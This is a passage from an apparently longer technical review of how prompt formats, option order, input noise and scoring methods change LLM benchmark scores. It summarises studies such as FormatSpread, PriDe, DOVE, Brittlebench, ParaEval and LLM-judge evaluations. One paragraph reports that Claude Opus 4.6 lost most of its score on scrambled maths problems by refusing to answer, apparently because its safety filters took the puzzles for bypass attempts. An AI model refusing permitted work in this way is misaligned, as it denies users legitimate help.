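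FormatSpread then draws a random sample from the formats that are equivalent to the task's original one. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 answers, so the program searches for the extremes on a fixed budget. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. After N items, of which the model got S right, this is

Beta(α + S, β + N − S)

where α and β encode a starting guess. In each round, the program draws one random value from every format's distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, tests it on a small batch of new items and updates its distribution. Formats that do badly soon stop winning the draw, while formats with few results have wide distributions and keep getting chances. This procedure is called Thompson sampling. Half of the budget goes to finding the best format. The other half goes to finding the worst, with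 the lowest draw winning and the earlier results carried over. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, the search came within one point of the sample's true spread. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats missed it by up to four points.

Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with only ten random prompt formats per task. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the gap for LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points on one task. These were few-shot tests with one or five solved examples in the prompt, so they don't directly measure the spread in zero-shot scores. Scores still varied with the format even though the solved examples used the same format as the question.

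Spread cannot shrink as an evaluator adds formats. Going from 10 to 20 formats would raise it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, whose largest spread was 56 points. Because GPT-3.5's median comes from 320 formats, it is a better result than a direct comparison with the 7.5 from ten formats suggests.

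Some of the large differences came from a single edit. Each row here is a different task:

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Colons after "passage" and "answer" become spaces | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Space added after the double colons in "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Sentence labels [I] and [II] become [A] and [B] | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Space removed after the double colons in "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
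| "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" become lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| "Passage" and "Answer" become capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

In the first row, rank classification took whichever of the four labels the model ranked highest as its answer, so the model could not lose points by writing something unusable. Its score of 4.3% means it ranked a wrong label first almost every time, while guessing would have scored about 25%.

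The table doesn't show a general rule for writing a good format, since adding a space after a double colon helped on one task and removing it helped on another. Sclar and colleagues tested this more generally by making one edit to a format, then a second, and checking whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, which is what random shuffling would produce. Improving a format by small steps is therefore unlikely to work.

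Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible formats when comparing models, but they accept a single format from someone building a product who only needs one that works.

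### Option order and option labels

Multiple-choice tests add another source of variation, because the evaluator has to put the options in some order and label them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU exam question and tested models zero-shot:

| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
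|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA 30B was 14 points behind GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original order and 3 points ahead when every correct answer was moved to A. On 1,000 questions with equal numbers of correct answers in each position, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Ordinary benchmarks don't put every correct answer under one letter, so the extreme figures illustrate this bias and are not typical leaderboard scores. When positions are balanced, the average score doesn't reveal the bias, but the model still loses points on questions it would answer correctly without it.

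A model that chooses A too often could be favouring the letter or whichever option comes first. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, and by removing the letters. They grouped questions by whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D, and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU this was 5.5 points originally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. From tests on 20 models, they concluded that the letters were the main cause and that position had a smaller, irregular effect. Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo that the options were in random order didn't help, and asking it to think step by step reduced the bias only to 4.5.

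Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, are less sure that position matters so little. When they shuffled whole options in tests of 11 models, bias rose in some models and fell in others, by widely varying amounts, and they consider this result inconclusive. Replacing A to D with rare symbols also did not settle the question, because bias still changed unpredictably when they shuffled the symbols or the option texts. Removing the letters also changes the task, because the model has to produce or score a whole answer instead of a letter. There is strong evidence that labels matter, but how much of the bias comes from labels and how much from position probably depends on the model.

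Alzahrani and colleagues were mainly interested in leaderboards. Changes to option order, option symbols or the scoring method moved some models by up to eight places out of 11. Yi-6B dropped from third to seventh or eighth under some of the changes, while Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B never moved by more than two places. To compare rankings, the researchers computed the share of model pairs that kept their order, which would be about half if a change reordered the models at random:

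| Change to the MMLU prompt | Pairs that kept their order |
|---|---|
| Correct answer always A | 45.5% |
| Correct answer always D | 85.5% |
| Common symbols ($, &, #, @) as labels | 68.9% |
| Rare symbols as labels | 73.3% |
| Options shuffled (three subjects only) | 56.4% |
| Subject name removed, or "Correct Answer:" for "Answer:" | over 90% |

The figure for shuffled options overstates the instability. It comes from three subjects with about 100 questions each, and most models scored between 33% and 40% on them, so a few lucky answers could change their ranking. The last row suggests that small edits to an instruction matter little, at least on MMLU, where the question and its options make up most of the prompt.

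### Correcting for a preferred letter

An evaluator can cancel the bias by asking each question several times with the options in different places and averaging the probabilities. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways. Rotating them so that each appears once under each letter takes only four orders, but that still requires four times as much computation as asking once. Zheng and colleagues devised a method called PriDe that requires less computation. It estimates the bias on a few questions and removes it from the rest, without needing the correct answers.

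PriDe assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two things:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option under that letter)

A model's prior for an answer letter is its tendency to choose that letter whichever option it labels. To estimate the prior, PriDe rotates the options of one question and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Every option appears once under every letter, so the model's beliefs about the options add the same amount to each letter's average. Any remaining difference between the letters is due to the prior.

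In an invented question with two options, X and Y, a model gives A 80% and B 20% when X is under A, odds of 4 to 1. When Y is under A, it gives A 90% and B 10%, odds of 9 to 1. It chooses A both times. Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean of the odds, √(4 × 9) = 6, so the prior is 6 to 1 in favour of A. Dividing the first odds by the prior gives 4 to 6, or 40% for X and 60% for Y. Dividing the second gives 9 to 6, which is also 60% for Y, so the model leaned towards Y in both orders.

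PriDe does this for a small share of the test questions, averages their priors, and divides the model's probabilities on all the other questions by that average. With 5% of the questions and four options, this adds 15% to the computing. On average over 20 models, it reduced bias more than rotation did for the same small amount of computing, and it usually raised accuracy a little. It mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence.

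PriDe depends on the prior being similar from one question to the next. Zheng and colleagues found it fairly stable, but accuracy sometimes fell slightly when they estimated it on one kind of question and applied it to a very different kind. PriDe also needs the probability of each letter. OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they approximated them by sampling 100 answers per prompt.

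### DOVE

The experiments so far mostly changed one aspect of the prompt at a time. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied five together: six styles of option label, seven separators between options, six option orders, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and zero or five solved examples. These combine into 6,552 prompts per item. They took 100 items from each of 78 datasets and published more than 250 million outputs from Llama, OLMo and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

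OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%. One of the six answer orders always puts the correct option first. A model that nearly always picks the first option would score close to 100% with that order and close to zero with one that never puts the correct option first. The range includes results from both ordinary format changes and an order that no real test would use.

Habba and colleagues also measured the effect of each aspect of the prompt separately by averaging over all the others. Mistral's accuracy still differed by 8 points between phrasings of the instruction, so averaging over layouts doesn't remove the effect of wording. Its score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average in 35 of the 57 MMLU subjects, which fits what Mizrahi and colleagues found for the official templates of LMentry. Scores varied less when the prompt included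 five solved examples, but they still covered a range of more than 20 points in the datasets that Habba and colleagues plotted.

Choosing the best label style, the best separator and so on independently was a better way to predict which prompt would do well than taking the best complete prompt seen so far, until the researchers had tens of millions of results. The effects of these choices therefore add up to some extent. This seems to conflict with the erratic behaviour Sclar and colleagues saw after successive edits, but a few strong effects, such as that of option order, could be predictable even if the many small ones are not.

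DOVE has thousands of answers per item, so it can also show which items a model got wrong with every prompt. Failing with every prompt is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than failing with one.

### Brittlebench

DOVE covers only small open models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, alongside six from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The researchers, most of them at Meta, applied four kinds of change to existing benchmarks:

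- Word-level noise: typing errors, missing function words, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt.
- Augmentation: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrase: GPT-4o rewrites the question with other words, with another sentence structure, or freely.

These changes affect the questions as well as the instructions, so Brittlebench measures how well a model handles messy input in general, not just its sensitivity to an evaluator's template. An evaluator who writes ten templates normally puts the same clean question into all of them.

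Romanou and colleagues counted a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. They used GPT-5 to judge the four riskiest kinds of word-level noise and found 5 failures in 2,400 questions, so 99.8% kept their meaning. One cause of failure was a split in "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. Three annotators also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

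The check shows that the questions could still be answered, but not that they were as easy to read as before. By default, the program that adds typing errors selects each word with a probability of 50%, and few people mistype words that often.

The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, GPQA (graduate-level science) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). The table gives the zero-shot drop in percentage points from the clean questions to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six:

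| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
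| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

These are worst cases, and picking the worst of several changes produces a positive number even when the differences are only random variation. The figure for word-level noise is also the worst of six changes, while the figure for each other kind is the worst of three, so word-level noise was more likely to show a large drop. Opus's 6.49-point drop came from runs of spaces that fell inside words. Its score fell by 4.56 points with missing function words, 4.28 with typing errors and only 0.19 with spaces around punctuation.

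Word-level noise lowered the scores of large and small models about equally. Padding hardly affected the commercial models but considerably lowered the scores of some open ones. Quotation marks around the prompt reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, about what guessing would achieve.

Paraphrases lowered scores less than any other kind of change for every model except GPT-5 and Qwen3 4B, and they raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have paraphrased the questions into more standard language, which would make them easier. Each question also got its own paraphrase, so an unlucky wording on one could be offset by a lucky wording on another. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction, the edit applied to every item, so its effect could not average out. The small drops in Brittlebench therefore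 do not prove that it is safe to rely on a single instruction.

The GPT-5 results look odd, partly because its clean score was 74.0%, below the 75.7% of Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. Every augmentation and paraphrase also lowered its score by between 4.0 and 5.7 points. Even adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, although padding had almost no effect. Such similar losses may share a cause in how the researchers ran the model or read its answers. They ran each prompt once, so the data can't rule this out. The loss from paraphrasing also varied greatly between benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points.

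A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any swap and excludes the two commercial models. The rank correlation measures how far the order moved, and is 0.94 if two neighbours out of six trade places. Spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, slightly worse than one such swap, but line breaks around the prompt lowered it to 0.63.

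Asking Opus to reason step by step hardly reduced the effect of word-level noise on its accuracy. In a separate test with three kinds of this noise, accuracy fell by 2.79 points without the reasoning and 2.38 points with it.

Romanou and colleagues also tested two benchmarks in which the model writes its own answer. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level noise reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied broken words into its code and the code no longer ran. The noise did not usefully preserve the task, since a program has to spell its variables correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding reduced the same model's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points.

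### Typing errors and scrambled text in reasoning models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used a lighter dose of errors. They altered 10% of the words, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics:

| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
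|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more vulnerable to typing errors, although Ku found that reasoning models scored about the same on the LSAT with three different prompts. Those prompts changed the instructions and left the questions intact, whereas a typing error can damage information that the model needs. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the failures on GSM8K involved numbers. A reader can usually guess a misspelled word from its context, but not a wrong digit. Filler words such as "um", which lengthen the prompt without damaging anything, had almost no effect on the open models. Running a spell-checker first did not reliably restore the scores.

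In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text far more thoroughly but told the model how to undo it. They applied 13 reversible transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Some reversed the word order, some interleaved two problems letter by letter, and some wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The model had to decode each problem before solving it, so the test is more like a puzzle than an ordinary format change.

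Of the three commercial models, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Claude Opus 4.6 52%. Claude's loss came mostly from refusals to answer, which would look like mathematical errors in the score alone. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. Among the open models, Nemotron 7B lost 53% and Qwen3 30B lost 47%. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, so a model that used too many tokens decoding the text could fail without making a mistake.

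GPT-5.4 thus handled a scrambled page better than a few typing errors. The scrambled problems kept all their information and came with instructions for recovering it, while the typing errors removed some information and came without such instructions. The two tests also used different questions, so the size of the difference means little.

### Reducing format sensitivity at test time

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on 52 tasks and eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used a prompt with two solved examples as the baseline and measured the spread in scores across ten formats.

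Batch calibration did best. Like PriDe, it estimates a model's general lean towards certain answers without using the correct ones, but it doesn't rotate the options. It averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch of items and subtracts that average:

score(y) = log p(y | item) − average over the batch of log p(y | item)

Batch calibration subtracts each answer's average, which cancels a model's tendency to favour "yes" on every item. It significantly reduced spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them, with almost no extra computing. It fails when one answer really is much more common. If "yes" is correct for 90% of the items, its average should be high, and subtracting it removes useful information. When Seleznyov and colleagues built datasets of that kind, the performance of batch calibration dropped more than that of any other method.

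Averaging a model's probabilities over several formats reduced spread on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one very bad format could distort the average. Fine-tuning on examples in varied formats raised accuracy considerably but, at this scale, reduced spread on only one model.

Format affected the scores of larger models less. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On single tasks, the spread for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points. Because the probabilities of commercial models may not be available, Seleznyov and colleagues had each large model answer every item in several formats and took the most common answer. A single bad format distorts this vote less than it would an average. Voting reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1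 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and it narrowed the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. However, it requires running every item once per format.

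## How answers are scored, and how much of the variation scoring causes

Batch calibration changes a model's score without changing the model or the prompt. It acts on the last step of a test, in which the evaluator uses the model's probabilities or text to mark each answer right or wrong. Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from this step, because a scoring method that works on the answers to one template can fail on the answers to another, lowering the score even if the model could answer the question both times.

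### Rank classification

Rank classification takes the most probable answer option as the model's answer:

answer = the option y with the largest p(y | prompt)

An option's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options tend to lose to short ones. Length normalisation compensates by averaging the log-probabilities over the option's n tokens:

score(y) = [log p(y₁ | prompt) + … + log p(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)] ÷ n

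Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 10%, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%. The longer option has a total probability of 8%, so it loses. Normalising for length by averaging the logarithms is equivalent to comparing geometric means, which are 10% for the short option and about 43% for the long one, so the long one wins. Neither formula is right in general. Normalisation can overrate a long name whose last tokens follow almost automatically from the first.

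Synonyms cause a different kind of error. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and several strings can express the same answer when the test lists only one of them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". With invented probabilities, the result could look like this:

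| Continuation | Among the options? | Probability after the question | Probability after a neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub | no | 40% | not needed |
| a bath | no | 20% | not needed |
| puddle | yes | 5% | 0.01% |
| whirlpool bath | yes | 2% | 0.001% |

The model assigns 62% of its probability to some kind of bath, but it gets the question wrong because it gives "puddle" 5% and the correct answer, "whirlpool bath", only 2%.

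Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:".

score(y) = p(y | question) ÷ p(y | neutral text)

"Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so a probability of 2% is 2,000 times its usual level. The factor for "puddle" is only 500, so the method picks "whirlpool bath", which is correct. The method is named after the logarithm of this ratio, the pointwise mutual information (PMI).

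The three formulas can give one model very different scores with the same prompt. These are zero-shot results for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Test | Raw probability | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

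PMI was best or tied for best on most of the 16 test sets at every model size, but each formula was best in at least one case. On HellaSwag, many of the wrong endings sound strange on their own, which helps identify them as wrong. PMI does less well there because its division removes much of this evidence.

PMI did not make scores less dependent on the template. On a sentiment test with 15 templates, it raised the average accuracy of all eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, but it also raised the standard deviation across templates for seven of them. Part of that rise comes from the higher averages, because a model that scores close to 50% with every template varies little.

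Competition from synonyms matters less once the prompt lists the options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) calculates a limit on the harm it can do. If the top option has 55% and the runner-up 35%, only 10% is left for all other strings. Even if all of those strings were synonyms of the runner-up, adding their probability would bring the runner-up to only 45%, and it would still lose. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models. For models that benefited from seeing the options, PMI generally lowered accuracy. PMI is mainly useful for base models and for prompts that leave the options out.

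### Contextual calibration

A model can also be biased towards one answer word regardless of the item. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 was more likely to predict words that were common in its training text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Contextual calibration measures this preference by putting a text without content, such as "N/A", where the item would go. A sentiment prompt should then give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each. With one prompt that contained two solved examples, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

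score(label) = p(label | item) ÷ p(label | "N/A")

If a real item gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.58 ÷ 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 ÷ 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". The correction adapts to each template's bias because the rest of the prompt stays in place when that bias is measured.

In zero-shot tests of the largest GPT-3 model, calibration raised accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 22.0% to 59.7% on the test with 14 topics. Accuracy on RTE, the inference test from the GPT-3 paper, stayed at 57.8%. Gains of 30 points or more suggest that the model could often tell the categories apart, but the cut-off between them was in the wrong place. With one sentiment prompt, moving the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%.

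Zhao and colleagues also tried 15 formats for the sentiment test, this time with solved examples in the prompt. Calibration raised both the average and the lowest accuracy and reduced the variation between formats. A shifted preference of this kind may also explain why one format lowered accuracy to 4.3% in Sclar and colleagues' experiments, which used rank classification.

Estimating a model's preference for certain answers from an empty input fails when that input is not neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes this problem for a test of whether a sentence answers a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", the two texts match, so the model favours "entailment" and the correction introduces a new bias. Batch calibration avoids this by estimating the preference from real items.

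### Rewording the answer options

Rank classification makes a score depend on how the benchmark's author worded the options. To isolate this effect, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained some models on English web text, some on a Spanish translation of it, and another on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back. The models should have learned much the same facts in different words, yet their scores differed. At one billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary English text scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy and 44.5% on HellaSwag, while the one trained on back-translated text scored 70.0% and 40.1%.

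Their method, ParaEval, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to write about five alternative wordings of every option. Each option then gets the score of its most probable wording:

score(option) = the largest log p(wording | question) among the option's wordings

This reduced the gap on ARC-Easy from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, the ordinary model's 4.4-point lead became a 1.3-point lead for the back-translated one. The MMLU gap between the English and Spanish models with 3 billion parameters shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5. The older corrections had done much less. In a separate comparison on ARC-Easy, the English model led the Spanish one by 5.3 points with raw probabilities, 8.0 with normalisation by tokens and 4.4 with PMI.

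Janeiro and colleagues also tried giving only the correct answer its best wording, which raised accuracy by several points. That gain is weak evidence of knowledge, because an option scored on the best of six wordings will beat options with one wording more often, whether or not the model has learned the fact. ParaEval gives every option several wordings, so its comparison is much fairer. It also lowered some scores. The English model fell from 44.5% to 41.5% on HellaSwag, possibly because awkward wording had made some wrong endings less likely to be chosen.

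The argument for ParaEval assumes that translation preserved the knowledge in the training text, so that a smaller gap means a better measurement. The back-translated English model is the stronger evidence because testing it involves only one language. For prompt sensitivity, the result means that rewording only the instruction misses the accidental variation caused by the wording of the answer options.

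### Answer extraction

Chat models normally write out their answers, and fixed rules for extracting the chosen option can fail. Suppose the correct option is B, the template specifies the form "Answer: B", and the model writes "Option B is right, although A is tempting." A rule that searches for the word "Answer" extracts nothing, and one that takes the last single letter extracts A, so both mark a correct reply wrong. With another template, the same model might have written "Answer: B" and been marked correct.

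Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured such errors in an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One of these, RedSage-Bench, comes with three rules for reading multiple-choice replies. The rules require an exact match with the correct answer, require the reply to begin with it, or search the reply for a letter. Berriche and colleagues applied all three to the same stored replies:

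| Model | Exact match | Correct beginning | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |

Primus-Merged usually gave the correct letter and then added prose. RedSage-Qwen3 scored 50 points below Llama 3.3 under the exact-match rule but level with it under the other two rules. For five of the ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three scores were within two points of each other. The choice of rule therefore matters most for models that add text to their answers.

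Extraction can also inflate a score. In one CTI-Bench task, the model assigns software flaws to standard categories. The released scoring program excludes replies from which it can't extract an answer. It extracted answers from only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct, so it reported a score of 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standardised settings and scoring, Gemma 4 scored 70.9%.

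### One model, three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* attributes the difference to three evaluation programs scoring the same exam questions in three ways.

The original MMLU program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM, a program from Stanford, had the model generate a letter and marked the question wrong if the model produced any other word. The leaderboard used a program from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which compared the probabilities of complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

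| Model | Letters compared | Letter generated | Complete answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B lost 15 points on the leaderboard, and Falcon 40B moved from third place to first. GPT-NeoX scored close to chance with answer letters but did better with complete answers. It may have been able to identify some of the correct answers without being able to connect them to their letters.

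The prompts also differed a little. EleutherAI's program left out the line naming the subject and put "Choices:" before the options. These differences are unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, since Alzahrani and colleagues later found that removing the subject name barely changed MMLU rankings. All three programs also put five solved examples in the prompt. The examples show the model that it should answer with a letter, which probably explains why comparing the letters' probabilities and generating a letter gave such similar scores. Without examples, the two methods' scores could differ more.

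Contributors to EleutherAI's program then changed its MMLU scoring to match the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) retested the major models by having them generate the letter of each answer. It used the same prompts for every model except Claude and published all the prompts and answers.

The choice between probabilities and written answers still matters for recent models. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma 4 got 86.6% when Berriche and colleagues ranked the options by probability and 45.7% when they extracted the letter from its reply. Qwen3.6 got 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by extraction. The two methods therefore rank the models in opposite orders, each with a gap of more than 27 points.

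### Hua and colleagues' test with twelve templates

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply matches. It can treat "Option B is right" and "Answer: B" as the same answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to find out how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring.

The study tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to give 12 templates per benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differed in the instruction, the option labels and how they asked for the answer. The models always output the most probable next token, so sampling could not cause differences between templates. Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged the answers.

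The six benchmarks needed different conventional scoring methods:

- ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice science tests, scored by rank classification.
- NarrativeQA asks questions about long stories, and the score is the word overlap with a reference answer. "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference is "50 years".
- MATH consists of competition problems. A program extracts the final expression and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference.
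- SimpleQA asks for short facts and has no rule-based scoring, so Hua and colleagues used only the judge.

The largest change was on ARC-Challenge. With rank classification, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% over the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point and the average accuracy was about 90%, so the low scores came from the scoring method and not from a lack of knowledge.

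Hua and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between every pair of templates, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order. The table gives the averages, along with a result from their human check:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
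| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations for the three multiple-choice tests cover the four open models. With all seven models, the judge's correlations rise to between 0.90 and 0.95, partly because models that differ more in ability are easier to rank.

On MATH, the rules did as well as the judge, so a judge is unnecessary where a program can recognise different ways of writing the same answer. The MATH prompts also contained solved examples, which make extraction easier.

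For the human check, three students graded answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, using Gemma 2's answers for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1 mini's for the others. This produced 10,800 judgements in total. The students' majority verdict agreed with the judge's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also agreed less with each other.

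The pattern also appears in an older model, Llama 2 7B, from 2023. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Hua and colleagues conclude that the scoring caused much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work.

### How far that conclusion holds

The multiple-choice experiment changed both the scoring method and what was scored. Rank classification uses the model's probabilities, whereas the judge scores the model's written reply. Five of the 12 templates also prescribe a form for the answer, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction will put most of its probability on the word "I", and the relative probabilities of the answer letters at that point may mean very little. This would explain how Gemma 2 could fall to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The experiment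 is strong evidence that rank classification fails with some templates, but it doesn't show that good rules for extracting answers from the written replies would have failed too.

The judge made average scores stable, but individual answers still changed with the template. On GPQA, the students gave Gemma 2's answers the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions. The scoring can't be responsible, because people did the grading. Requiring all 12 verdicts to match is a strict test, and GPQA is hard enough that a small model must guess often. Its guesses may change with any edit to the prompt, and the gains and losses then largely cancel in the average. This variation is acceptable for estimating overall accuracy, but one template can't reliably show whether the model can answer a particular question.

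Rankings on GPQA also remained unreliable. The correlation between templates improved from 0.15 to 0.50, but two templates could still order the four open models quite differently. Using a judge also does little to reduce the variation caused by wording that changes the content of an answer. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen used judges throughout their test of invented creatures, and scores still differed by more than a point out of ten between paraphrases.

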